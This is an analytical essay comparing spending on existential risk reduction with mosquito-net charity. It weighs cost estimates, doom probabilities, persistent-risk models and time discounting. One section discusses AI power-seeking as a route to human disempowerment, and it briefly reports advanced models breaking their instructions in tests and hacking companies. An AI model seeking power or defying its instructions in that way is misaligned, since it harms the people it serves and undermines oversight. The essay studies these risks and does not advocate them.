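Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 820,000 expected deaths. The charity could prevent the same number for about $4.1 billion, so reducing the risk is the better choice only if it costs less than that. If years of life matter rather than deaths, the limit falls to about $2.7 billion, because a saved child gains perhaps 60 years, provided no catastrophe comes first, while the average person has about 40 left.

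Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated whether reducing extinction risk is worthwhile for someone who doesn't count future generations. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and adopted other researchers' assumption that spending $1 billion a year would cut that risk by a hundredth. One year's spending would lower that year's risk from 0.01% to 0.0099%. At that rate, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points costs $100 billion. Extinction would have deprived the 7.6 billion people then alive of about 247 billion years of life, and Lewis put the average cost of saving one of those years at $9,200, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

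By comparison, if saving a child costs $5,000 and the child lives another 60 years, each added year costs about $83. Lewis accepted that, on his figures, the best health charities do much better than risk reduction. But he thought risk reduction still compared well with health spending in rich countries, and that people who reject the impersonal view should therefore not treat it as worthless.

The main weakness of Lewis's estimate is that he had to assume both the risk and how easily money reduces it. He called his assumptions conservative, and several readers agreed. In the comments on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, one reader supposed that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years and that an extra $1 billion of safety research would remove a hundredth of that risk. On those assumptions, saving a life would cost only $125, and reducing the risk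 by 0.01 percentage points would cost about $100 million.

Another reader argued that Lewis had left out most of the benefit, because a programme that could stop an extinction-level pandemic would also stop many smaller ones. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* makes the same point about asteroid defence, which people fund mostly to avert smaller disasters. A third reader doubted that the average life contains more good than bad. Lewis replied that most people in nearly every country surveyed describe themselves as happy.

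In a 2021 online discussion, donors and researchers estimated how much should be paid to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. One participant was comfortable paying $100 million if the estimate of the reduction was solid, but leaned against paying $1 billion. He based his figures partly on a project that people had recently become willing to fund. Another gave $1 billion as a gut estimate. A third got $34 million to $340 million by working backwards from a prominent adviser's belief that grants for the long-term future are 10 to 100 times as effective as grants for global health, but warned that this was the wrong way to find the answer. One person gave a figure of $20 billion for research into faster responses to new diseases, and considered it a conservative minimum. Another participant calculated what the world should be willing to pay and got $70 billion to $100 trillion,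 depending mostly on the discount rate.

These figures mix what donors would pay for a reduction in risk with what the reduction costs. A foundation may be willing to pay up to $1 billion for a reduction that nobody can deliver at that price.

### What governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied the rules that the American government uses for road safety to a ten-year programme of spending on prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring waterways for new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war, and AI safety. The programme would cost less than $400 billion, including up to $10 billion for AI safety.

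They judged that the programme would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. At the Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life, $7 million, and with a discount of 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is worth $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is worth $517 billion.

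Passing this test is much easier than beating mosquito nets. The programme costs $2.2 million per American life saved, or about $80,000 per life when people in all countries are counted. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the cost falls to $16,000 per life, still three times the net charity's cost. A government that already spends millions of dollars to save one citizen should pay for the programme. But a donor who is free to help anyone would do better with nets, unless she can pick out the programme's cheapest parts.

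She might also persuade the government to pay. If a $1 million campaign raised the chance of the whole programme going ahead by one in 10,000 (an invented figure), it would save an expected 500 lives, mostly with taxpayers' money.

The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a vast number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. One in 1,000 is the same 0.1 points, so this restates their judgement without testing it.

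In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considered only the risk from AI. If an American life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people, so he thought spending large sums to reduce AI risk could be reasonable too.

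In Jones's baseline model, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Unlimited spending could halve this risk, and spending one year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. When Jones ran it ten million times with different inputs, the optimal amount averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did too little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones argued for spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

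The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's inputs. He calculated that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost 158% of a year's GDP and remove only two thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the model seems to include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it included all ten years' cost, the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend in the baseline case would be zero. Spending would be worthwhile only if the starting risk were above about 2.4%. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% to 10% is well above that, so Jones's conclusion may be right, but not for someone who believes his cautious 1%.

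Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, questioned Jones's assumption that people would pay as much to prevent everyone's death as the sum of what they would pay to prevent each death separately. She tested it against spending on asteroid defense. By her rough estimate, the United States spent at most $3 billion to cut the chance of a devastating impact on the country over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones used. People may care less about extinction than he assumed, or they may find such small probabilities hard to judge.

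Chevalier also pointed out that a country can't keep the benefits of preventing extinction for itself. Every government therefore has a reason to let others pay, and most spend almost nothing on asteroid defense. This is partly good news for donors, because work that governments neglect is more likely to have cheap opportunities left.

### How the ranking changes

The estimates of what it costs to lower the risk by 0.01 points differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

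| Basis of the estimate | Cost of a 0.01-point reduction | Expected deaths averted per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Working back from an adviser's beliefs, 2021 discussion | $34 million to $340 million | 2,400 to 24,000 |
| Reader's estimate for AI safety, in reply to Lewis | $100 million | 8,200 |
| Gut estimate, 2021 discussion | $1 billion | 820 |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred figure | $8 billion | 63 |
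| Faster responses to new diseases, 2021 discussion | $20 billion | 41 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious figure | $40 billion | 13 |
| Lewis | $100 billion | 8 |
| Jones, first dollars in the baseline case | $900 billion | 0.9 |

The estimates differ in what they cover. The 2021 discussion was about existential risk, which includes disasters that leave survivors, and Shulman and Thornley considered only the next decade. In their rows, each catastrophe counts as five billion deaths.

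At the illustrative figure of $1 billion, Ana's $1 million averts 820 expected deaths through risk reduction, about 200 through charity, and at most about 86 through hastening, assuming her money has the average effect per dollar spent on it. If risk reduction costs ten times as much, her donation averts 82 deaths that way, well below charity and about level with the maximum for hastening. If it costs a tenth as much, her donation averts 8,200, about 40 times as many as charity. Someone who counts only people now alive can therefore put either charity or risk reduction first, depending on how much they think risk reduction costs.

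No measurement confirms any figure in the table. GiveWell can compare villages that received a medicine with villages that didn't, but nobody can compare a world where an existential risk project was funded with one where it wasn't. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* considers measuring a more immediate outcome, such as whether lobbying leads to new laws. Most types of project are too few in number or too unusual for a proper trial. A fellowship that trains researchers might compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed out, but that would measure its effect on careers, and someone would still have to guess how much each career lowers the risk.

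A project could also do more harm than good, as Karnofsky feared the Singularity Institute would. Some donors distrust any estimate this speculative, however large the expected benefit. Others would fund many such projects and accept that most will achieve nothing.

### Who would do the job otherwise

Ana might have more influence through her work than through her savings, but someone else would often do the same job if she didn't. If she takes a post at an AI company, she adds the difference between her work and that of the next-best candidate, plus whatever that person does instead. At a famous company that pays well, the next-best candidate is probably very good.

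Suppose that 10,000 people, an invented number, set the pace of AI progress and contribute equally. A year of one person's work then brings superintelligence forward by about 53 minutes. If superintelligence ended ordinary deaths, that would save about 6,200 people. If Ana is 5% better than the person who would otherwise have the job, her year in it would save about 310 more people than theirs.

Measuring her influence by money gives a much lower answer. If employing her for a year costs $1 million, her work brings the arrival forward by the same 43 seconds as before, which saves 86 lives even if nobody could replace her. Counting people makes each worker seem about 70 times as important as counting dollars does. Counting people is more accurate if talent limits progress, and counting dollars is more accurate if chips do. In either case, her work helps people now alive only if a slightly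 earlier arrival doesn't add too much risk.

One of the replies to Lewis gives a rare estimate of the effect of a single safety researcher. Its author had helped build a model in which 10,000 researchers working for ten years lower existential risk by one percentage point. Each year of one person's work would lower the risk by one in ten million, averting 820 expected deaths if the catastrophe is extinction. He admitted that the figure was "pulled from the air", and later thought the effect might be ten times smaller, or 82 expected deaths averted.

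Safety research is a far smaller field than in that model. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full-time in 2025, including those in policy and other non-technical jobs, and the field has probably grown since. In a small field, an extra person can still take up problems that nobody is studying, so Ana might do more good than the average researcher in a field of 10,000. But if organisations are turning away good applicants because they lack money or managers, she would mostly take a job that one of those applicants would have done, and a donation or a talent for management would help more. Participants in the 2021 discussion disagreed about whether the work was short of people or of money.

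Ana could also work for a charity or for an organisation that directs money to charities. GiveWell spent $23 million on its own operations in 2025 and expected its grants to save 86,000 lives. If her research made those grants 0.1% more effective, she would save 86 lives a year, or 860 if it made them 1% more effective. This work is useful because estimates can be wrong, and someone who finds an error like the one from 2011 can move a lot of money to a better programme.

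Or she could take whichever job pays best and give away her salary. Donating $100,000 a year to the charity would save about 20 people a year. If she earned the money at an AI company, she would also have to count the effects of her work. If that work raised the risk of extinction by one in 410 million a year, the expected deaths would offset all 20 lives saved.

### Does safety research speed up AI?

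Some research that makes AI safer also makes it more useful, and therefore more profitable. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to get AI to do what people want, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Critics argue that this attracted users and investors and so sped up the AI race. Christiano, who had worked on the method at OpenAI, answered in 2023 that simpler techniques would have made the models nearly as useful. He also thought that withholding the method would mostly have delayed progress until someone used it, after which AI would have caught up quickly.

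Even a small acceleration could matter. Suppose Ana's safety work averts 820 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that bringing superintelligence forward by a year would save 62 million people but raise the risk of extinction by two percentage points. Her work would do more harm than good if it also brought superintelligence forward by more than about four minutes a year. If an earlier arrival would make humanity safer, those four minutes would add to the good she does.

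Safety research is most likely to speed up AI when companies want it for their products, as they do with research on making models follow instructions more reliably. Testing models for dangerous abilities, improving security and working on international agreements are less likely to speed AI up, and preparing for pandemics hardly affects it at all. Companies would probably fund the research they want for their products anyway, so Ana's contribution to it is likely to be small. If she is equally good at several kinds of safety work, she has two reasons to choose one that companies don't want for their products.

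## What follows if humanity is doomed, or safe, whatever anyone does?

When Ana compares safety research with mosquito nets, she assumes that humanity's fate is not yet settled, which some people dispute. If humanity is bound to destroy itself, or bound to survive, no donation can change the probability of catastrophe, so trying to reduce existential risk is worth nothing.

### A high risk can still be reduced

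The case for reducing existential risk fails only if nobody can change the probability of doom. Ana can accept that doom is very likely and still have a strong reason to work against it. A man who falls into the sea without a life jacket will very probably drown, but a rope thrown from the boat could save him. People can help him even though he is in more danger than a man with a 60% chance of surviving a disease that no doctor can treat.

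A very high risk does usually make the same effort less effective. Suppose that a given amount of effort always multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor, which is the same as adding a fixed amount to their logarithm, the log-odds. If p is the probability of survival, a small shift ε in the log-odds raises p by about

ε × p × (1 − p).

Raising the odds of survival by a small fraction ε increases the probability of survival by about 0.25ε when the chance of doom is 50% and 0.0099ε when it is 99%, so the same effort adds about 1/25 as much. The table shows the effect of a project that raises the odds by 1%, counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive.

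| Chance of doom | Rise in the chance of survival | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 points | 800,000 |
| 10% | 0.09 points | 7.3 million |
| 50% | 0.25 points | 20 million |
| 90% | 0.09 points | 7.4 million |
| 99% | 0.01 points | 810,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 points | 82,000 |

Effort may not work like this. If survival now depends only on one treaty, doom could be very likely and a campaign for the treaty could still greatly improve the odds. But if survival requires a dozen unlikely successes, achieving one of them barely improves the odds.

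Ana also doesn't have to decide whether doom is inevitable. If she is 80% sure that it is, her work on risk keeps a fifth of the value it would otherwise have. She would need to be almost certain of doom before she could ignore the chance of preventing it.

### Who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain

Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known people who predict doom, but their prediction is conditional. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) summarises the claim in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. Their colleague Aaron Scher said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that he expected catastrophe if humanity builds superintelligence with its current methods and understanding.

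Both statements begin with "if". *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* quotes an article for *Time* in which Yudkowsky wrote that learning to build superintelligence without killing everyone could easily take 30 years. He wanted development shut down, because people could prevent the disaster he described by not building superintelligence. Suppose that building it brings a 99% chance of death and that a ban would work. A campaign that makes the ban one percentage point likelier raises humanity's chance of survival by 0.99 percentage points, even if the ban remains unlikely.

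Most AI researchers give much lower figures. The research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading venues, and 1,580 answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and that the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for a year earlier. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, some as high as 100%. Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything.

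Only about one in ten of the people invited took part, and AI Impacts thinks the sample includes too few employees of the leading companies. Wording can also affect the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisation randomly gives researchers different versions of the question, and all three versions had a median of 5% or 10% in 2023, which suggests the result doesn't depend on one odd phrase. The researchers could still be wrong, since, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, nobody has a track record of predicting AGI.

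In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Many explained that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, so they don't consider the risk fixed. Such a catastrophe also need not end humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a process able to wreck the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill every survivor.

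Some people close to the technology are more worried. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects higher estimates, including about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's figure assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic experts, and the highest estimates came from three mathematicians who put the risk before 2050 at 60% to 80%. By the log-odds rule, effort is still more than half as effective when the risk is 80% as when it is 50%.

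Thorstad thinks the usual argument for AI catastrophe is too weak to support high estimates of the risk. According to that argument, AI systems with many different goals will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. For catastrophe to follow, AI systems would have to put power so far above everything else that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused for sensible moral reasons.

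The refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system can describe the right thing to do and then do something else. TVW mentions reports of advanced models that broke their instructions in tests and hacked real companies, though those incidents are much less extreme than a bid for permanent control of the world. Thorstad's argument is a good reason to doubt that catastrophe is nearly certain, but a much weaker reason to think it is very unlikely.

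### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". The title was partly an April Fool's joke, but he seriously argued that humanity would almost certainly fail to make superintelligence safe, and that people should keep working on the problem anyway.

He suggested that they aim for dignity, which he measured by humanity's log-odds of survival, so doubling the odds always earns the same amount. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns as much dignity as raising it from 33% to 50%. People who need a realistic hope of success to stay motivated would then have a goal they can achieve.

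Yudkowsky also wanted to guard against wishful thinking. People who believe that everyone will die unless a particular miracle happens may assume the miracle and plan around it. He thought that lucky surprises do occur, but rarely the one a person has chosen in advance, and that people who plan around an imaginary one won't be ready to use a real one. He objected to desperate and unethical schemes because most of them would do harm and still not work.

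Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, doubted that the "die with dignity" attitude would raise the odds of survival, even for someone who accepts that doom is likely and that log-odds are the right target. He found it demotivating and depressing. In card games, an "out" is a card that could turn a losing hand into a winning one, and a good player who is behind plays as though it will come.

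Dignity is also a poor guide to where effort does the most good. Suppose Ana gives 90% credence to a grim world, where the chance of doom is 99%, and 10% to a hopeful one, where it is 50%. One project would raise the odds of survival by 1% in the grim world only, and another would do the same in the hopeful world only. The first has nine times as much expected dignity, but it adds only 0.009 percentage points to humanity's overall chance of survival, while the second adds 0.025. Ana should choose the second, although she thinks it will probably turn out to be useless.

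This is close to what Ladish recommends, and it doesn't require Ana to believe that the hopeful world is likely. Yudkowsky's warning still applies if she makes several hopeful assumptions at once. If five independent assumptions each have a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 1 in 100,000.

### If every century is dangerous

Humanity could also be doomed even if no single disaster is certain. If the risk stays high century after century, a disaster will eventually end humanity. Thorstad argued in *High risk, low reward* that such persistent risk greatly reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe now.

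Suppose each century of human life is worth v and carries a risk r of extinction. Humanity has a probability of 1 − r of getting through the first century, (1 − r)² of getting through the first two, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

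Now suppose Ana cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later centuries. She raises the chance of getting through this century by f × r. If humanity does get through, it has this century's value, v, plus an expected future of v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. Her work is therefore worth

f × r × v/r = f × v.

In this model, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating it is worth just one century, because the same danger returns in the next. A reduction of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is high: 0.05 centuries if the risk is 20%, compared with half a century if it is 2%. Greater danger therefore doesn't make risk reduction more important in this model,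 contrary to what people who warn of great danger usually think.

Thorstad tried several changes that might rescue the usual view. At r = 20%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v if the value of a century grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth is worth 100 times the first, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of time. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century is worth only five ninths of v. All of these values would be much higher if the risk were low, but humanity would then not be doomed.

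A century of human life is still worth a lot. With 8.2 billion people, v is 820 billion years of life. At a 20% risk, lowering this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth v/2,000, or 410 million years. Saving that many years with mosquito nets would cost about $34 billion. For a donor who counts only people now alive, the figure was $2.7 billion. Thorstad's model removes the billion-year future, but it leaves a case for risk reduction about 12 times as strong as the one that ignores future people. It also strengthens the case for speed relative to risk reduction. With an expected future of 500 years, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about five years, rather than the 10 million years justified by a billion-year future.

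### How soon could the danger pass?

The usual reply is the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. By analogy, someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards, should do nearly anything to survive the weekend. If the same daily risk lasts all year, they will almost certainly die, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

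Thorstad accepts that the hypothesis would make risk reduction very valuable, provided the dangerous period is short and later risk is very low. He calculated how many centuries of human life a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth, assuming a 20% risk per century until the danger ends.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
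|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that such a sharp fall in risk is coming. New technology has made the world dangerous, and future technology will be more powerful. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad replied that they say little about how. One way might be for the world to unite, because a united world would care about all its people, not just one country's share. But India and China each hold more than 15% of the world's population, so unity would make safety less than seven times as important to them. Thorstad allowed for a factor of up to 20 and still thought the fall in risk had to be much larger. He also doubts that people will become rich and careful enough to escape the danger, as they do in the growth models.

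Settling other planets might protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord estimated the risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 over the next century, out of a total risk of one in six. Most of the rest comes from engineered diseases and AI, and a colony on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Distant star systems would be safer, but reaching them would take many millennia, and by then it would probably be too late.

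Thorstad set aside one of the main routes out of danger, superintelligence, because he considered it too complicated for the paper. If most of the present danger is the step risk of launching superintelligence, that danger ends with a successful launch, and the superintelligence could also help people control other dangers. The omission is serious because many people who give high estimates of risk think of the danger this way. But superintelligence might also bring new dangers, and a power strong enough to suppress every danger could become a permanent tyranny.

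Uncertainty favours risk reduction more than Thorstad's conclusion suggests. Suppose Ana gives 10% credence to a danger that lasts two centuries and is followed by a risk of 0.01%, and 90% to a 20% risk that lasts forever. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 160v from the first possibility and 0.9 × 0.1v from the second, or about 16v. The first possibility provides more than 99% of that value, even though she thinks it unlikely. The two would contribute equally only if she lowered her credence in the first to about 0.06%. Thorstad's objections are reasons to doubt the time of perils, but they don't seem strong enough to justify a credence that low.

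### Doom from birth order

Two well-known arguments for the view that humanity is probably doomed do not identify what will kill it. The doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed, starts from how many people have lived so far.

Roughly 100 billion people have been born. Suppose the total number of people who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that the two seem equally likely at first. If Ana thinks of herself as a random member of all the people who will ever live, she is certain to be among the first 200 billion if the total is 200 billion, but has only a one-in-1,000 chance of being among them if it is 200 trillion. By Bayes' rule, the fact that she is among them lowers the probability of the larger total from 50% to about 0.1%.

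The weakest step is the idea that Ana is a random member of all the people who will ever live. She could equally well count her own existence as evidence. A history with 1,000 times as many people gives her 1,000 times as many chances to exist, which exactly cancels the effect of her early birth and returns the probability of the large history to 50%. But this rule is strange too, because it favours any theory that implies more people, before anyone has looked for evidence. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right.

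The doomsday argument removes most of the advantage that a vast future gives to risk reduction, but someone who accepts it can still think the effort is worthwhile. Suppose Ana's work would have raised the chance of the large history from 50% to 51% before she considered her birth order. Once she takes it into account, the same work raises the chance by only about 0.004 percentage points. But 0.004% of 200 trillion people is still about eight billion, as many as are alive today, compared with two trillion without the doomsday argument.

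### Doom from the silence of the stars

The other argument starts from the absence of visible aliens. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and many are billions of years older than the Sun, yet astronomers have found no sign of a civilisation that spread among them. Some step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that settles space must therefore be extremely unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter.

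The hard step may be one that humanity has already passed, such as the origin of life or of complex cells. If it lies ahead, nearly every civilisation at our stage dies or stops expanding. Bostrom has argued that finding independently evolved life on Mars would be bad news, because it would mean that the early steps are easy and the hard one is more likely to lie ahead.

If a million civilisations have reached our stage and a late filter stopped them all, many of them presumably saw the danger and tried to avoid it. To get past the filter, humanity would need to do something that none of them did. A late filter is therefore a better reason for fatalism than an AI researcher's high estimate of the risk.

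But the silence doesn't show that the Great Filter is late. Perhaps life almost never begins, which would explain the silence without a filter ahead of us. People can exist only where all the early steps happened, so the fact that they happened here is little evidence of how hard they are. Ana might still lean towards a late filter, and so worry more, if she counts her existence as evidence, which is the rule that defeats the doomsday argument. If the filter is late, more civilisations reach our stage, so she has more chances to be in one of them.

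Superintelligence is also a poor candidate for a late filter. An AI that killed its makers and wanted resources would probably spread through space, so astronomers should be able to see signs of it. They have seen none, which suggests, if anything, that such AIs are rare. A late filter would more likely be something that leaves nothing behind that could spread through space, such as a war or an engineered disease.

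### If others would fill the universe

If other civilisations exist and will eventually settle the stars humanity would have reached, human extinction would be a smaller loss, because those stars would still be used. The present generation would lose just as much.

In a 2007 response to Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste, an investor who writes about AI and economics accepted that the chance that most of the universe is already occupied could overturn the paper's conclusion. But he thought that chance would have to be very high, and he hadn't found a plausible argument that it was.

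The arithmetic supports him. Suppose Ana is 90% sure that others would take all the stars humanity could have settled and use them just as well. A tenth of the expected value would still depend on human survival, so with a billion-year future, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of one million years instead of 10 million. The justified delay would fall to one year only if she saw about a one in 10 million chance of being wrong.

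She also can't assume that other civilizations would do as well as humans. They might be kinder or far crueller, and they might arrive so late that many galaxies have moved out of reach. An asteroid that kills everyone would leave the stars to them, but a hostile superintelligence could take the stars first. If Ana believes that there are good civilizations out there, she has less reason to worry about asteroids and pandemics, but hardly less reason to worry about AI.

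### What a saved life is worth before the end

Life-saving charity also loses value if humanity is doomed. A child saved by a mosquito net might normally live another 60 years. If everyone dies in ten years, the net adds only ten years to the child's life. At $5,000 per life saved, the cost of each added year rises from about $83 to $500.

Conversely, the child may live to see superintelligence succeed. Bostrom puts the average life after a successful launch at 1,400 years, so even a small chance of success greatly increases the child's life expectancy. The table's figures rest on the assumptions that the decisive event comes in ten years and that the child is still alive then.

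| What happens in ten years | Years a saved child gains | Cost per added year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 60 | $83 |
| Everyone dies | 10 | $500 |
| 50% chance that everyone dies, otherwise life goes on as usual | 35 | $143 |
| 99% chance that everyone dies, otherwise people live 1,400 more years | 24 | $208 |
| 50% chance that everyone dies, otherwise people live 1,400 more years | 710 | $7 |

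Long lives raise the value of both nets and preventing extinction, so they don't give nets an advantage. If humanity has even odds of surviving and 1,400-year lives are at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth as much as saving 1.6 million children, which would cost about $8 billion.

A short future can likewise lower the value of both charity and risk reduction. Moving from a 50% to a 99% chance of doom makes the same safety effort about 25 times less effective. But if survivors would live ordinary lives, the value of saving a child also falls, from 35 expected years of life to 10.5. Safety work therefore becomes only about 7.5 times less attractive relative to bed nets. Nets are clearly better only if the chance of doom is close to 100% or nobody can change it.

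A donor who expects the end soon should also give soon. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist with no skills in AI safety, reasoned that if superintelligence goes horribly, he won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need his help much. Both possibilities led him to give more to global health now. Another participant in the online discussion, Caleb Maresca, pointed to outcomes in between. AI might replace most workers, leaving billions of people poor and making savings much more valuable, so a donor who had waited could do more good. A third, Jackson Wagner, thought that someone who is more than 99% sure of doom could reasonably fund technical safety research, a worldwide halt to AI, or charities that help people soon. Such charities look best if the other two options are hopeless.

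The choice of charity may change as well. If the world has ten years left, research that would take 15 years to produce a cancer treatment is wasted, but relieving pain this year is worth as much as ever. Mosquito nets fall in between, because they prevent illness and grief immediately but provide most of their benefit over the following decades.

### If humanity is safe anyway

If nothing can destroy humanity or ruin its future, trying to reduce risk achieves nothing, for the same reason as before. The case for speed becomes stronger, because hastening superintelligence no longer adds any risk. Bostrom cautiously estimates that every second of delay in settling space loses 10 trillion possible lives. On the impersonal view, even the 43 seconds that $1 million might buy would therefore be worth far more than the nets. This assumes that hastening superintelligence brings forward the settlement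 of space by the same amount of time, and that humanity's end, if there is one, doesn't also come sooner.

The result is much less dramatic if only people now alive count. Removing the risk doesn't make Ana's money more effective at hastening AI. At average effectiveness, $1 million would still save at most about 86 people that way, while giving it to charity would save about 200. To do better than charity, she would have to find an unusually effective way to hasten progress, or do it through her work.

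Survival alone doesn't make the future safe. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown, but TVW quotes him as saying the biggest danger is centralised control of AI. If such control became permanent and bad enough, it would count as an existential catastrophe. Even smaller differences in how good the future is, if they lasted, could matter more than reaching the singularity a little sooner.

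People may also be confident about safety because they expect others to work for it. One reader of Hanania's article suspected that some optimistic forecasters assume governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. Some experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Their estimates were low partly because they expected risk reduction to succeed. Somebody still has to do that work, although Ana may find that enough people already are.

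For the same reason, a world that is safe at the present pace might not be safe at twice the pace. To support hastening, Ana needs to believe that humanity would survive even if people like her did speed things up. Suppose she is 90% sure of that and thinks that speed adds risk in the other 10% of cases. If only people now alive count, getting superintelligence a year sooner then helps as long as it adds less than about eight percentage points of extinction risk in those cases. Without her confidence, the limit would be 0.8 points. On the impersonal view, with a billion-year future, her confidence raises the limit only from one in a billion to one in 100 million.

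## Is it reasonable to give future people little weight?

Even a donation that could change humanity's fate would do little good if people in the far future count for little. Ana might think they do because they come later, because nobody suffers a loss if they never exist, because their lives may be bad, or because she may owe more to people who are close to her or in need today. Any of these reasons could lead her to buy mosquito nets rather than try to reduce existential risk or hasten the singularity.

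### Discounting for time alone

With a pure time preference of 1% a year, a happy year 70 years from now counts about half as much as one today, merely because it comes later. If every future year were as good as this one, an endless future would be worth only about 100 such years, because the weights 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on add up to about 100. At 0.1% a year, it would be worth about 1,000. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill argue that our effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today, but they accept that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument.

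Economists often discount future money at several percent a year, partly because people will probably be richer later, so an extra dollar will help them less, and because a promised benefit may never arrive. Neither reason implies that a future person's pain matters less than ours.

Almost all philosophers who have written about pure time preference reject it, according to Lloyd's *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (2021). The mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" in 1928 and blamed it on a weak imagination. Parfit held that a difference in timing is morally neutral in itself. Because distance in time only roughly correlates with things that do matter, such as uncertainty, he thought we should take those into account directly. The economist Tyler Cowen, who joined Parfit in writing against discounting, agreed. Economists as a group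 are more divided. In one survey of specialists, which Greaves and MacAskill cite, only 38% favoured a zero rate of pure time preference.

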